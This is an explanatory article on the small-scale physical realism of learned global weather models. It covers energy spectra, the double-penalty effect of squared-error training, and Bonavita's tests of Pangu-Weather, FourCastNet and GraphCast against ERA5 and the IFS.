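# Physical realism of learned global weather models at small scales: FourCastNet, Pangu-Weather and GraphCast

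## Global weather models and the scales at issue

A global weather model is a computer program that starts from an estimate of the atmosphere's present state (winds, temperatures, pressures and humidity worldwide) and computes its state hours or days ahead. From the 1950s until recently, the models that forecasters relied on solved equations of physics. In 2022 three groups published neural networks that make forecasts after being trained on past weather data: FourCastNet, led by the chip maker NVIDIA; Pangu-Weather, from Huawei Cloud; and GraphCast, from Google DeepMind and Google Research. Each takes a minute or less on one processor to produce a forecast that takes a supercomputer about an hour.

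The usual measure of forecast error is the root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared error across all grid points. One standard test variable is the height at which the pressure is 500 hectopascals (hPa), about 5.5 km up, which shows the large-scale pressure pattern. The figures in Bi, Xie and colleagues (2023), *Accurate medium-range global weather forecasting with 3D neural networks*, give Pangu-Weather a five-day error of about 30 metres for 2018, compared with 34 metres for the IFS, the physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), and 49 metres for a single FourCastNet forecast. Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) report in *GraphCast* that their model beat HRES, the single high-resolution forecast of the IFS, on 90 per cent of 1,380 combinations of variable, height and lead time. Large weather systems dominate these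 scores. At scales below roughly 1,000 km, the learned models' forecasts are too smooth, partly because of how the models were trained.

### Two ways to make a forecast

A physics-based forecast model divides the atmosphere into a three-dimensional grid and uses equations to calculate how momentum, mass, heat and moisture change in each cell. The computer advances all cells together by a short time step, then repeats. Clouds and thunderstorms are often smaller than a cell, so the model uses an approximate formula for their net effect, which is called parameterization. Bi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Pangu-Weather*, count this among the main sources of error in such models. HRES uses cells about 9 km wide and 137 levels, and a ten-day run takes around an hour on 11,664 processor cores. The equations describe conservation laws, and Bonavita (2023), in *On some limitations of current data-driven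 weather forecasting models*, points out that they automatically enforce balances between wind, pressure and temperature.

A forecast needs a complete starting state, but satellites, balloons and weather stations leave gaps. Forecasting centres fill these gaps by data assimilation, in which they adjust a short earlier forecast to fit new observations as well as the known errors of both allow. ERA5 repeats this process for past decades with one fixed version of the IFS, from 2016, using observations in twelve-hour windows. It provides hourly fields on a 0.25-degree grid (about 28 km at the equator) and at 37 pressure levels. ERA5 is partly a product of a physics-based model with a grid spacing of about 31 km and carries that model's balances and limits, so researchers' common description of it as "ground truth" is slightly too strong. Bonavita's comparison of spectra shows more energy in HRES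 than in ERA5 at wavelengths shorter than about 200 km, probably mainly because HRES has a finer grid.

A learned model replaces the equations with a function F that has millions of adjustable numbers. Training presents it with the ERA5 state at some past time and compares its output with the ERA5 state six hours later (or one hour, or twenty-four). The difference, averaged over grid points and variables, is the loss. An optimiser nudges the adjustable numbers to lower the loss, and repeats this over some forty years of weather. The finished model makes a long forecast by rollout:

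X(t + 6 h) = F(X(t)), X(t + 12 h) = F(F(X(t))), and so on.

A one-week forecast takes 28 six-hour steps. The procedure does not explicitly enforce conservation of mass or the balance of forces. Pathak, Subramanian and colleagues (2022) state in *FourCastNet* that their model imposes no physics constraints. If a learned model's forecasts obey a physical law, it is because obeying that law lowered the loss during training.

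### The three models

| | FourCastNet | Pangu-Weather | GraphCast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Transformer with Fourier mixing | Three-dimensional transformer | Graph network on a spherical mesh |
| Grid | 0.25° | 0.25° | 0.25° |
| Contents | 20 variables on five levels | 69 variables: 13 pressure levels and the surface | 227 variables: 37 pressure levels and the surface |
| Input | One state | One state | Two states, six hours apart |
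| Time step | 6 hours | 1, 3, 6 or 24 hours | 6 hours |
| Loss | Error summed over two steps | Mean absolute error | Mean squared error |
| Longest forecast in training | 12 hours | 24 hours (one step) | 3 days |

FourCastNet's design comes from image recognition. The model cuts the world map into square patches, eight grid cells on a side, and turns each patch into a list of numbers. It then applies a Fourier transform, which rewrites the map as a sum of waves, so that distant patches can influence each other. It adjusts the waves, shrinks the weakest coefficients to zero and transforms the result back. This method takes little computation, which made the fine grid possible; earlier learned models had mostly worked at 2 degrees or coarser. Pathak and colleagues trained the model first on single steps, then on pairs of steps in which the second started from the model's own output. A separate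 network estimates rainfall from the forecast fields.

An ordinary Fourier transform treats the map as flat and so mishandles the poles. In *Spherical Fourier Neural Operators*, Bonev, Kurth and colleagues (2023) replaced the flat waves with spherical harmonics, the natural wave patterns of a sphere. They kept the 0.25-degree grid, the six-hour step and the training on one step and then two. The change removed the artefacts at the poles and kept rollouts stable for a simulated year (1,460 steps), against about 25 days for a comparable flat version. This stability made the forecasts more realistic, but Bonev and colleagues found little difference in accuracy between the flat and spherical versions at five days. Several weather and climate models have since adopted the spherical layers, according to *A library for differentiable signal processing and machine learning on the sphere* (2026);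 FourCastNet 3 combines them with layers that handle local features.

Pangu-Weather treats height as a third dimension, so its patches are small blocks of air. Because errors accumulate with every step of a rollout, Bi and colleagues trained four separate networks, for steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours, and always apply the longest that fits. A 56-hour forecast takes two steps of 24 hours, one of 6 and two of 1. A week takes 7 steps, while the one-hour network alone would need 168. The forecast may jump where it switches from one network to another. Bi and colleagues trained each network only on a single step of its own length, with absolute error as the loss. Bonavita notes that this loss differs from that of the other published models, since squared error is more common.

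GraphCast passes information along the edges of a mesh. To build the mesh, Lam and colleagues started with an icosahedron (a solid with twenty triangular faces) and split each triangle into four, six times over, until 40,962 nodes covered the globe evenly. They kept the long edges of the coarser meshes as well as the short ones, so information can cross an ocean along a few edges. They first trained the model on forecasts of one six-hour step, then lengthened the forecasts in stages to twelve steps, with the squared error averaged over the full three days.

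All three networks do much of their computation on a grid coarser than that of their output: FourCastNet's patches are 2 degrees wide, Pangu-Weather's are 1 degree and then 2 in its middle layers, and GraphCast's nodes are roughly 120 km apart. The one piece of evidence at hand suggests that this coarseness is not why their forecasts lack fine detail. Guo, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) halved the patch width in *FourCastNeXt*, a version of FourCastNet retrained with less compute. At ten days, its forecast had about as much fine-scale power as the original's, and both had less than ERA5. This is weak evidence, because the comparison covers one variable in one forecast and they had changed other things too. The training loss is a more likely cause, but explaining why requires a way to measure detail.

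### Scales, spectra and effective resolution

Meteorologists classify weather systems by size. The synoptic scale, roughly 1,000 to 4,000 km, covers the ordinary highs and lows on a television weather map. Sub-synoptic structures measure several hundred kilometres and include the core of a deep cyclone, where the winds are strongest, and small secondary lows that form along fronts. The mesoscale extends from that size down to a few kilometres and includes sea breezes, clusters of thunderstorms and the ring of violent wind around a hurricane's eye. These boundaries are conventions, and a single storm can straddle them. A cold front may be a thousand kilometres long but less than a hundred wide, a width of three or four cells on a 0.25-degree grid.

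The kinetic energy spectrum puts numbers on this. Any map of the wind is a sum of waves of different lengths, and the wavenumber k counts how many of them fit around the globe, so that the wavelength is about 40,000 km divided by k. The energy at wavenumber k is

E(k) = ½ Σ (|u|² + |v|²),

where u and v are the strengths of the eastward and northward wind in each wave pattern of that wavenumber, and the sum runs over all such patterns. One wave contains both a crest and a trough, so a feature 250 km wide belongs to wavelengths of about 500 km.

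In the real atmosphere, the wind's kinetic energy E(k) falls roughly as k⁻³ across the synoptic range, so halving the wavelength reduces the energy to an eighth. Below about 400 km (wavenumber 100) the slope flattens towards k^(−5/3), and halving the wavelength leaves nearly a third. Small scales therefore hold more energy than they would if the synoptic slope continued, but the amount is still small. If the two slopes held exactly and met at wavenumber 100, all motions shorter than 400 km would hold about two or three per cent of the wind energy from wavenumber 10 upwards. A score that adds up squared wind errors will therefore barely change if a model lacks these motions. For this reason, *PhysMetrics.Weather* (Kasteleyn, Maier and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for the physical consistency of learned models, compares the logarithms of spectra, so that a halving of energy counts the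 same at every scale.

Grid spacing limits the detail a model can represent. A wave needs at least two grid points, so a 0.25-degree grid cannot represent wavelengths shorter than about 56 km. Waves of 60 or 100 km fit on the grid but may not be present at their proper strength. A model's effective resolution is the shortest wavelength it represents at the proper strength. Even in physics-based models, this is usually several times the grid spacing, because their designers damp the shortest waves to keep the calculation stable. The gap between grid spacing and effective resolution can be much wider in a learned model. Bonavita put the effective resolution of Pangu-Weather at 500 to 700 km.

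Such figures depend on where one draws the line. Kasteleyn and colleagues divide the forecast's energy by that of ERA5 at each wavenumber,

R(k) = E_forecast(k) / E_ERA5(k),

and take the wavelength at which R stays below one half for five wavenumbers running. Bonavita looks for the point where the two curves visibly part, a stricter standard that gives a longer wavelength for the same forecast. Numbers from different studies are comparable only when the thresholds are. And since ERA5 is itself short of energy at the smallest scales, a model with R = 1 throughout would still be smoother than the air outside.

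### The double penalty

Training a model to minimise squared error can remove detail that the training data contain, because blurring a forecast lowers its expected error when a storm's position is uncertain. Suppose that a storm of strength 10 is certain to appear tomorrow in one of two neighbouring cells, with an even chance of either. A forecast that puts the storm in one cell has no error half the time. The other half of the time, the squared error is 100 in the cell where the storm was missed and another 100 in the cell where it was wrongly forecast, so the expected error is 100. A forecast of 5 in both cells always has an error of 25 + 25 = 50, half as much, even though a pair of half-strength storms cannot occur. Squared error counts a misplaced storm twice, once as a miss and once as a false alarm, which meteorologists call the double penalty.

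Pangu-Weather uses absolute error, which behaves differently. With two cells, each option has an error of 10. With three equally likely cells, the sharp forecast is wrong two times in three, with an error of 20 each time, so its average error is 13.3. Spreading the storm evenly also gives 13.3, but forecasting no storm anywhere gives a lower error of 10.

| Expected error | Two cells, squared | Two cells, absolute | Three cells, squared | Three cells, absolute |
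|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full storm in one cell | 100 | 10 | 133.3 | 13.3 |
| Storm spread evenly | 50 | 10 | 66.7 | 13.3 |
| No storm | 100 | 10 | 100 | 10 |

The forecast that minimizes squared error is the mean of the possible outcomes, and the one that minimizes absolute error is their median. When the outcomes are spread symmetrically, as they often nearly are for temperature, the mean and median coincide and the choice of loss matters little. For an intense, local feature that is absent from a given grid cell in more than half of the possible outcomes, the median in that cell is zero.

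The same argument applies to the spectrum. The amplitude of a wave can be written as m + e, where m is the part that the starting state determines and e is the part it leaves undetermined, which averages zero. On average, the true wave has energy m² + e². The forecast with the smallest squared error is m alone, so R(k) equals the fraction of the energy at that scale that is still predictable. A forecast that added a realistic but independent guess at e would have the right energy, but its squared error would rise by e² on average, doubling as in the storm example. Because small scales become unpredictable first, a network that minimised squared error perfectly would first lose energy at short wavelengths. As the forecast lengthened, it would lose more energy, and the loss would spread to longer wavelengths.

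Bi and colleagues note in their 2023 Pangu-Weather paper that any regression method tends towards average values, and they warn that forecast extremes may be too weak. Lam and colleagues found that training GraphCast over more steps improved its scores at long range but made its forecasts blurrier. This is expected, because the state three days ahead is less certain than the state six hours ahead, so its mean is smoother. By this reasoning alone, FourCastNet, which was trained on forecasts up to twelve hours ahead, should blur less than GraphCast. But the reasoning assumes an ideal network, and a real one may also lose detail that was predictable.

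Blurring also affects how the models' well-known accuracy scores should be interpreted. HRES solves equations that do not average over outcomes, so it puts each storm in a definite place. When that place is wrong, it incurs a double penalty, once for missing the real storm and once for predicting a false one. To remove this disadvantage, Lam and colleagues fitted an error-minimising smoothing filter to each model's forecasts and repeated the comparison. GraphCast was still ahead on 88 per cent of the targets, down from 90, so blurring explains little of its lead in large-scale accuracy. The experiment does not test whether GraphCast's unfiltered forecasts look like real weather. Most later attempts to preserve small-scale detail begin by changing the training loss.

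### What physical realism can mean

Realism and accuracy are separate properties of a forecast. The actual weather from one January day obeys the laws of physics, but it would be a very poor forecast for another January day. Researchers use the word "realism" in at least four senses.

The first is realistic variance, meaning the right amount of energy at each scale, with peak winds and central pressures as extreme as those in nature. As the storm table showed, a forecast without realistic variance can have a lower average error than one with it. A correct spectrum is weaker evidence than it seems because it doesn't include the positions of features, so random noise with the right energy at each scale would also match it.

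Balance between variables is a stricter demand. Away from the equator and at synoptic scales, the wind nearly balances the pressure gradient against the Earth's rotation. The wind that would do so exactly is the geostrophic wind,

V_g = (1/f) k̂ × ∇Φ,

where Φ is the geopotential (height on a pressure surface, times gravity), f = 2Ω sin φ measures the Earth's rotation rate Ω at latitude φ, and k̂ points upwards. The remainder, the ageostrophic wind, is small but important, since it goes with the rising air that makes cloud and rain. Take a wind of 20 metres per second with an ageostrophic part of 2. An error of 1 metre per second is a respectable 5 per cent of the wind and half of the part that matters for the rain. Average error treats wind and pressure as separate columns of numbers, so it cannot tell an error that respects the balance from one that breaks it.

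Conservation means that over a few days the total mass of dry air in the atmosphere should not change, and total water and energy should change only by what enters and leaves. If a model's ordinary errors in surface pressure are 3 hPa, an upward drift of 0.1 hPa everywhere raises the root-mean-square error only to 3.002 hPa, but adds about 500 billion tonnes of air. Kasteleyn and colleagues test for such drifts by fitting a straight line to the global total over the length of the forecast. For water and energy, they compare the slope with that of ERA5 instead of with zero, because data assimilation keeps adding and removing small amounts, and ERA5's budgets do not quite close either.

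The last sense is a realistic response to changes. If someone warms a patch of the tropical atmosphere or shifts the starting state imperceptibly, the forecast should change as the real atmosphere would, and at the same speed. Scientists who use a model for experiments depend on this most. A score computed over a held-out year cannot test it, because ERA5 contains only the weather that occurred, not what would have followed from a different starting state.

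## Bonavita's tests of Pangu-Weather, FourCastNet and GraphCast

Massimo Bonavita, who leads a data assimilation team at ECMWF, examined Pangu-Weather's forecasts in *On the limitations of data-driven weather forecasting models* (2023) much as a forecasting centre examines those of a new physics-based model. He measured how much fine detail the forecasts held and whether their winds fitted their pressure patterns, then considered how far the results explained the model's good scores.

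Bonavita's 2023 preprint, which circulated under slightly different titles, covers only Pangu-Weather. He chose that model as representative of its generation and because its developers were early to adopt an open data and model policy. At a workshop in May 2024, he showed the same tests for FourCastNet and GraphCast in *On the potential and limitations of ML forecast models* (Bonavita, 2024). In the later *Geophysical Research Letters* article, *On Some Limitations of Current Machine Learning Weather Prediction Models*, Bonavita (2024) concluded that none of the three models properly reproduces sub-synoptic and mesoscale weather or matches the physical consistency of physics-based models. Except where another source is named, all the numbers from his tests below are for Pangu-Weather and come from the preprint. For FourCastNet and GraphCast, the evidence here consists of his general conclusions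 and other groups' measurements.

Most of the tests use Pangu-Weather forecasts started every three days from October 2018 to March 2019, about sixty in all. Bonavita compared them with ERA5 and with the operational IFS. For some tests he added ERA5 hindcasts, forecasts that ECMWF makes after the event with the same grid and version of the IFS as ERA5. The hindcasts are the fairer comparison because they are about as coarse as Pangu-Weather's training data, so differences between them and Pangu-Weather's forecasts are hard to attribute to grid spacing.

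### Missing energy at short wavelengths

Bonavita computed spectra of temperature and wind speed at 850 hPa (about 1.5 km up) and 250 hPa (about 10 km) for forecasts of 12, 24 and 120 hours. The IFS spectra hardly changed with lead time and stayed close to ERA5 up to about wavenumber 200. Pangu-Weather's spectra fell visibly below ERA5 starting between wavenumbers 60 and 80, from which he derived an effective resolution of 500 to 700 km. The shortfall was present at 12 hours and noticeably larger at 24, but grew little after that.

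Bonavita has placed the drop in activity at slightly different scales. In 2023 slides, *Hybrid NWP-Machine Learning or End-to-End ML?*, he described Pangu-Weather as underactive at all wavenumbers and heavily suppressed below about 400 to 500 km. In 2024 course slides, *Machine Learning for Model Error Estimation and Prediction*, he put the sharp drop at about wavenumber 50 and labelled it 400 km. A full wave at wavenumber 50 is 800 km long, so the label presumably refers to half a wave, the width of a single crest or trough.

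Pangu-Weather reaches 12 hours with two six-hour steps, 24 hours with a single 24-hour step, and 120 hours with five 24-hour steps. The loss of small-scale detail jumps with the first 24-hour step. If every step blurred the forecast equally, the five-day forecast would be far smoother than the one-day forecast. This timing suggests that the loss comes from training the network to minimise the error one day ahead. Such a network removes whatever is unpredictable at that range, and has much less to remove when it runs again on its own smooth output.

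A later mathematical argument supports this reading. Selz, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *On the effective resolution of AI weather prediction models*, found that an ideal, perfectly trained model approximately follows the mean of the possible outcomes for the lead times in its training loss. For Pangu-Weather's longest step that lead time is 24 hours, however long the rollout. (Strictly, its absolute-error loss favours the median.)

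### Why Pangu-Weather is not an ensemble mean

ECMWF also runs the IFS as an ensemble, starting from many slightly different states that are all plausible given the observations. Averaging the members keeps the features on which they agree and smooths out the rest. Because the mean of the possible outcomes has the smallest squared error, some researchers have described learned models as imitations of an ensemble mean that need little computation. Bonavita compared the spectra of the learned models with that of the ensemble mean and found that the learned models had more energy in some cases and less in others.

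| | Forecasts of 12 to 24 hours | Forecasts of 120 hours |
|---|---|---|
| ECMWF ensemble mean | Close to ERA5 | Reduced energy at synoptic scales |
| Pangu-Weather | Heavily damped beyond about wavenumber 60 | More synoptic energy than the ensemble mean; about as much or less beyond wavenumbers 120 to 140 |

The difference at five days comes from how Pangu-Weather was trained. By then the ensemble members disagree about the positions of highs and lows, so their average is weak even at synoptic scales. Pangu-Weather was trained to forecast one day ahead, when those positions are still fairly certain. It therefore still forecasts each low at nearly full strength in a single place on day five, when that place may well be wrong.

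The difference in the first day is harder to explain, because an ideal network trained on 24-hour forecasts should be about as smooth as a good 24-hour ensemble mean. Pangu-Weather may fail to learn some fine detail that is predictable. Alternatively, the ECMWF members may start out too similar at small scales, which would leave unpredictable detail in their average. The spectra are not enough to distinguish between these explanations, but they do rule out treating a single Pangu-Weather forecast as a substitute for the ensemble mean, and the scores below support this.

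### Balance between wind and pressure

A spectrum describes one variable at a time. To test whether the variables fit together, Bonavita calculated the geostrophic wind V_g from the forecast heights, took the rest of the forecast wind as the ageostrophic part V_ag, and compared their average strengths at each level:

r_geo = ⟨|V_ag|⟩ / ⟨|V_g|⟩,

where the angle brackets stand for an average over the area.

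The IFS stayed close to ERA5 at all lead times in the geostrophic wind, the ageostrophic wind and the ratio between them. In Pangu-Weather, both winds were too weak and weakened further as the forecast lengthened. The ageostrophic wind weakened proportionately more, so its ratio to the geostrophic wind was too low and kept falling. In a 72-hour forecast for 24 November 2018, the broad pattern of heights at 200 hPa looked plausible, but the strength of the ageostrophic wind did not.

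His second ratio uses the wind alone. Any horizontal wind u splits into a divergent part, which spreads out or draws together without spinning, and a rotational part, which swirls without spreading:

u = ∇χ + k̂ × ∇ψ.

The functions χ and ψ follow from the divergence δ (the rate at which air spreads out of a place) and the vorticity ζ (its rate of spin):

∇²χ = δ, ∇²ψ = ζ.

Bonavita averaged the absolute values of divergence (δ) and vorticity (ζ) over the globe and took their ratio, r_div = ⟨|δ|⟩ / ⟨|ζ|⟩. The ratio stayed roughly constant in the IFS forecasts and the ERA5 hindcasts. In Pangu-Weather it fell progressively with lead time, and the divergence itself also fell. His workshop slides describe a progressive loss of divergence in learned models generally, and their plots include FourCastNet and GraphCast. This did not surprise him, because divergent and ageostrophic winds are harder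 to predict than rotational and balanced ones, and training to minimise average error suppresses what is hard to predict.

Bonavita concluded that Pangu-Weather's winds and heights become increasingly inconsistent. That wording can mislead, because a low r_geo means the wind is closer to geostrophic balance than the wind in ERA5. Pangu-Weather's forecasts lack the normal departures from balance. For this reason, Kasteleyn and colleagues, in their year-long tests, score a model on how much its imbalance differs from that of the reference data, not on how small the imbalance is.

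These ratios may partly repeat the information in the spectra. Ageostrophic wind and divergence are concentrated at small scales, so smoothing any wind field lowers both ratios. Suppose the geostrophic and ageostrophic winds are 20 and 2 metres per second at large scales, and 3 and 2 at small scales. Energies add, so the total geostrophic wind is √(20² + 3²) = 20.2 and the total ageostrophic wind is √(2² + 2²) = 2.8, a ratio of 0.14. Erasing the small scales lowers the ratio to 0.10 without changing the balance at large scales.

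Beylich, Tempest and colleagues (2026) removed this effect in *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding*. They recomputed both ratios for 48 forecasts from 2020 with GraphCast and two other learned models, Aurora (also on a 0.25-degree grid) and ArchesWeather (1.5 degrees). Compared with unscaled ERA5, GraphCast and Aurora were slightly closer to geostrophic balance at most levels, and ArchesWeather's ratios were about 0.1 lower. When the team scaled ERA5 to match each model's energy at every wavenumber, most of the differences disappeared.

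So for GraphCast, at least early in a forecast, the low ratios are largely another measure of the missing energy. It is less clear whether the same holds for Bonavita's five-day results. The GraphCast and Aurora forecasts were single six-hour steps, the ArchesWeather forecasts were single 24-hour steps, and Pangu-Weather was not among the models. Smoothing may well explain most of the decline he found out to 120 hours, but showing this would require applying the same correction at each lead time.

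Beylich and colleagues also examined how balance develops inside the networks. They used a fitted linear map to convert the internal state after each layer into the form that the network's final stage takes as input, then ran that stage to produce weather maps. Features larger than about 1,000 km were close to balance from the earliest layers, with both ratios mostly at 0.2 or less. Smaller features started out less balanced, and both ratios fell by about 30 per cent between the first and last layers. At the last layer, r_geo was near its ERA5 value and r_div was below its ERA5 value. This is consistent with a network that has learned the large-scale relation between wind and pressure well but produces too little small-scale divergence. It is evidence against the idea that the models treat wind and pressure as unrelated variables.

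A learned model can also err in the opposite direction, by adding fine-scale noise. Pasquini, Baatsen and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the ability of a stretched-grid deep-learning weather prediction model...*, extended Bonavita's approach to Bris, a Norwegian Meteorological Institute model with a 2.5 km grid over northern Europe. They studied its forecasts of Poly, a windstorm that hit the Netherlands on 5 July 2023. Noise in Bris's output produced false gradients and significantly disrupted several balances. A gradient is a difference between neighbouring grid points, so noise too faint to notice on a map can dominate it. Pasquini and colleagues note that the reference analyses need not be strictly balanced themselves, because data assimilation pulls them towards observations. Like Bonavita, they therefore compared Bris with physics-based forecasts as well as with analyses.

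### Rising air and rain

Divergence matters to a forecaster because it governs vertical motion. Air that draws together near the surface has to go somewhere, and since the ground is in the way, it rises. The continuity equation, which expresses conservation of mass, makes this exact. With pressure p as the height coordinate and p_s as the pressure at the surface,

ω(p) = ω(p_s) − ∫ δ dp, integrated from p_s to p,

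where ω is the rate at which the pressure of a moving parcel of air changes. Rising air moves to lower pressure, so ω is negative in ascent. The vertical speed in metres per second is approximately

w ≈ −ω / (ρg),

where ρ is the density of the air and g is gravity.

A steady convergence of 10⁻⁵ per second shrinks the area of a patch of air by about 1 per cent every 17 minutes. If it extends from 1,000 to 500 hPa, a depth of 50,000 pascals, it gives ω = −0.5 pascals per second, or an ascent of about 7 centimetres per second at 500 hPa. A forecast with 40 per cent less convergence gives an ascent of just over 4 centimetres per second. Rising air expands and cools, and when it is saturated, its water vapour condenses roughly in proportion to the speed of ascent. If a forecast's convergence is too weak, it therefore has too little ascent and condensation where it should be raining.

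Pangu-Weather does not forecast vertical speed, so Bonavita calculated it from the forecast winds with these equations. He first tried the method on the ERA5 hindcasts, for which the IFS also computes vertical speed directly. The calculated field was unrealistic over mountains, where some pressure levels lie below the ground, but it matched the IFS's own field well qualitatively over oceans and low-lying land. He therefore restricted the averages to the sea and treated all the models the same way.

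Pangu-Weather's average vertical speed at 500 hPa was about 40 per cent below that of the ERA5 hindcasts and about half that of the IFS. The hindcasts' average was therefore roughly five sixths of the IFS value, so the coarser grid and older model version behind ERA5 account for about a third of Pangu-Weather's shortfall against the IFS. Much of the weakening occurred in the first 24 hours, as it did in the spectra.

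The averages cover only 7 to 10 September 2023. They take in many weather systems across all the world's oceans, so the 40 per cent gap is unlikely to be an accident of those four days, but its exact size could differ in another season. The gap is also not corrected for smoothness. Vertical motion is concentrated at small scales, so smoothing ERA5 to Pangu-Weather's level would remove some of its ascent too. Smoothness may therefore explain part of the weak ascent, but a forecaster who derives vertical motion from Pangu-Weather's winds will still get values that are too low.

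Rain is less closely tied to ascent in learned models than in the IFS. A physics-based model condenses water where its air rises, so weak ascent directly reduces its rain. Pangu-Weather does not forecast rain, FourCastNet uses a separate network for it, and GraphCast outputs six-hour rainfall and vertical wind as separate variables. GraphCast could therefore forecast a reasonable rain total with winds that would not have caused it. The ascent diagnosed from its horizontal winds shows that those winds and its rain may be inconsistent, but is little evidence of whether the rain is too light.

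### Typhoon Doksuri and Hurricane Lee

These defects are barely visible on ordinary weather maps. Bonavita compared three-day forecasts of surface pressure and wind and found Pangu-Weather's contours only a little smoother than those of the IFS. The difference was much larger for tropical cyclones, whose lowest pressures and strongest winds occur in a small area.

Typhoon Doksuri caused extensive damage in the Philippines, Taiwan and China in late July 2023. For 12 UTC on 26 July, the forecasts made 132 hours earlier gave these central pressures:

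| | Central pressure | Depth below an assumed 1,010 hPa |
|---|---|---|
| Observed (best estimate) | 944 hPa | 66 hPa |
| IFS | 957 hPa | 53 hPa |
| Pangu-Weather | 986 hPa | 24 hPa |

Assuming a typical pressure of 1,010 hPa around the storm, as in the last column, the IFS predicted about four fifths of the typhoon's depth and Pangu-Weather a little over a third. The storm remained an active tropical cyclone in the IFS forecast but became a shallow low in Pangu-Weather's.

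Bonavita gives no ERA5 hindcast for Doksuri, which leaves the 29 hPa gap between the two models partly unexplained. A 31 km grid cannot resolve the core of a typhoon as well as a 9 km grid, so Pangu-Weather would probably have made Doksuri too shallow even if it had reproduced ERA5 perfectly. The rest of the gap would come from Pangu-Weather smoothing the storm more than ERA5 does.

Hurricane Lee was the strongest Atlantic hurricane of 2023 up to the time of Bonavita's study, with a central pressure of 948 hPa at 00 UTC on 12 September. For this case he also included the hindcast, comparing its 120-hour forecast with those from the IFS and Pangu-Weather. He plotted the heights of the 500 hPa surface with the diagnosed vertical speeds. Pangu-Weather's hurricane was relatively shallow, as expected from the spectra and the weak ascent. It was also noisy, with a pattern of vertical motion that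 Bonavita found unrealistic.

Blurring would not create the noise. A smoothed hurricane should have a broad, weak ring or patch of rising air. If Pangu-Weather's hurricane had scattered patches instead, its small-scale winds were disorganised as well as weak, much like those of Bris in Poly, and matching ERA5's energy to Pangu-Weather's would not account for the disorganisation. But this is a judgement by eye about one forecast of one storm, and taking the divergence of winds amplifies small irregularities, so it is weaker evidence than the averages.

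### The starting data and the scores

Pangu-Weather nevertheless had lower average errors than the IFS in its developers' tests. Bonavita identified two things that flattered it.

Bi and colleagues started Pangu-Weather from ERA5 and compared it with operational IFS forecasts, which start from ECMWF's operational analyses. For a forecast starting at 12 UTC, ERA5 uses observations from 09 to 21 UTC, while the operational analysis stops at 15 UTC so that the forecast can be issued on time. Pangu-Weather's starting state therefore included observations from up to six hours further into the forecast period. Bonavita compared IFS forecasts started from analyses with the longer and shorter windows and estimated that the longer window adds about six hours of forecast skill. If the IFS error in 500 hPa height was growing by 8 metres a day at day five, six hours would be worth 2 metres, half of Pangu-Weather's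 reported 4-metre lead.

GraphCast's main comparison with HRES largely avoids this six-hour head start. Lam and colleagues started most of their forecasts at 06 and 18 UTC, when ERA5 uses observations from only up to three hours ahead, about the same as the operational analysis. They used 00 and 12 UTC to compare GraphCast with Pangu-Weather, but both models start from ERA5 and so have the same head start.

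To remove Pangu-Weather's advantage, Bonavita started it from the operational analyses, which may have put it at a slight disadvantage because it was trained on ERA5. For the winter of 2018–19, its errors in height, temperature and wind were broadly similar to those of the IFS for the first three days and marginally smaller from day three to day ten. The ensemble mean was clearly better than both at those longer ranges, particularly outside the tropics. This is expected from the spectra, since on day five Pangu-Weather still places highs and lows at definite positions and incurs the double penalty when those positions are wrong.

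Pangu-Weather's smoothness also made it look better than it was. *A Practical Probabilistic Benchmark for AI Weather Models* (2024) gives the limiting case of the double penalty, in which the forecast is for a time so far ahead that nothing is predictable. A realistic forecast then has twice the squared error of a forecast of the long-term average. The root-mean-square error of a single forecast from a perfect model is therefore √2 times that of a perfect ensemble mean, or about 41 per cent higher.

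In his workshop slides, Bonavita tested how much smoothing improves forecast scores. He measured the energy of the learned models relative to the IFS at each wavenumber and lead time, filtered the IFS forecasts to match, and scored them again. The filtering helped the IFS little for height and temperature, but for wind and humidity he concluded that smoothing largely explains the learned models' skill. The contrast is consistent with geostrophic balance, in which a wave's wind amplitude is proportional to its height amplitude times its wavenumber. Where wind energy falls as k⁻³, height variance therefore falls as k⁻⁵, so height has too little variance at short wavelengths for its removal to change the score much.

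This result is compatible with the test by Lam and colleagues, in which smoothing both models barely reduced GraphCast's share of wins over HRES. Lam and colleagues counted wins, and a model can still win after its lead shrinks a great deal. They also chose filters that minimised each model's error, whereas Bonavita filtered the IFS to match the learned model's spectrum. *On the effective resolution of AI weather models* (Selz, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that low effective resolution improves squared-error scores, especially at long lead times, and proposed rescaling the spectra before comparing two models.

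The part of the learned models' advantage that smoothness does not explain is probably real skill. Bonavita suggests that the models correct errors that the IFS makes repeatedly in particular weather situations. They can do this because ERA5, their target, includes observations that correct the IFS. He also lists a defect as a source of the advantage, which is that small-scale errors from thunderstorms do not spread to larger scales in these models as they do in physics-based ones. Tobias Selz and George Craig had documented this defect in Pangu-Weather.

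An ECMWF experiment supports the idea of error correction. Researchers there added a small neural network to the IFS to correct its systematic errors, and fitted it as part of data assimilation. Bonavita reports in his course slides that fitting the network over 24-hour windows closed about half the performance gap between the IFS and two learned models, GraphCast and ECMWF's own AIFS. The corrected IFS still solves the equations of physics, so blurring is unlikely to explain the improvement.

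### What the tests support, and the uses Bonavita sees

*A Generalized Richardson Number Diagnostic for Turbulence in the Free Atmosphere* (2026) notes that ERA5 does not reproduce the k^(−5/3) slope of the mesoscale spectrum. Because ERA5 is too smooth at these scales, Pangu-Weather's shortfall against it understates the model's distance from the real atmosphere. The shortfall against the IFS overstates how much detail was lost in training, since a network cannot learn detail from ERA5 that ERA5 does not contain.

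The missing energy is the best supported of Bonavita's findings, because it appears in two variables at two heights over a whole winter and has a clear cause in the training. The finding of weak divergence and ascent in Pangu-Weather's output is also well supported, but this weakness results largely from the missing energy and should not count as a separate failure. His broader claim that the models lack physical consistency is fair at small scales, but at synoptic scales Beylich and colleagues found GraphCast's winds and heights well balanced, at least in six-hour forecasts.

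In the preprint, Bonavita argues that Pangu-Weather is not a general-purpose simulator of the atmosphere. He compares it to statistical post-processing, in which forecasters correct the output of a physics-based model to reduce its average error, though Pangu-Weather needs only a starting state and does not have to wait for another model's forecast. He expects such models to serve users well in the medium range and beyond, where large weather systems control the outcome, physics-based models have sizeable systematic errors, and the user does not need all the variables to be consistent with each other. Planning for next week's temperatures meets these conditions, but predicting where a front will force air upwards does not.

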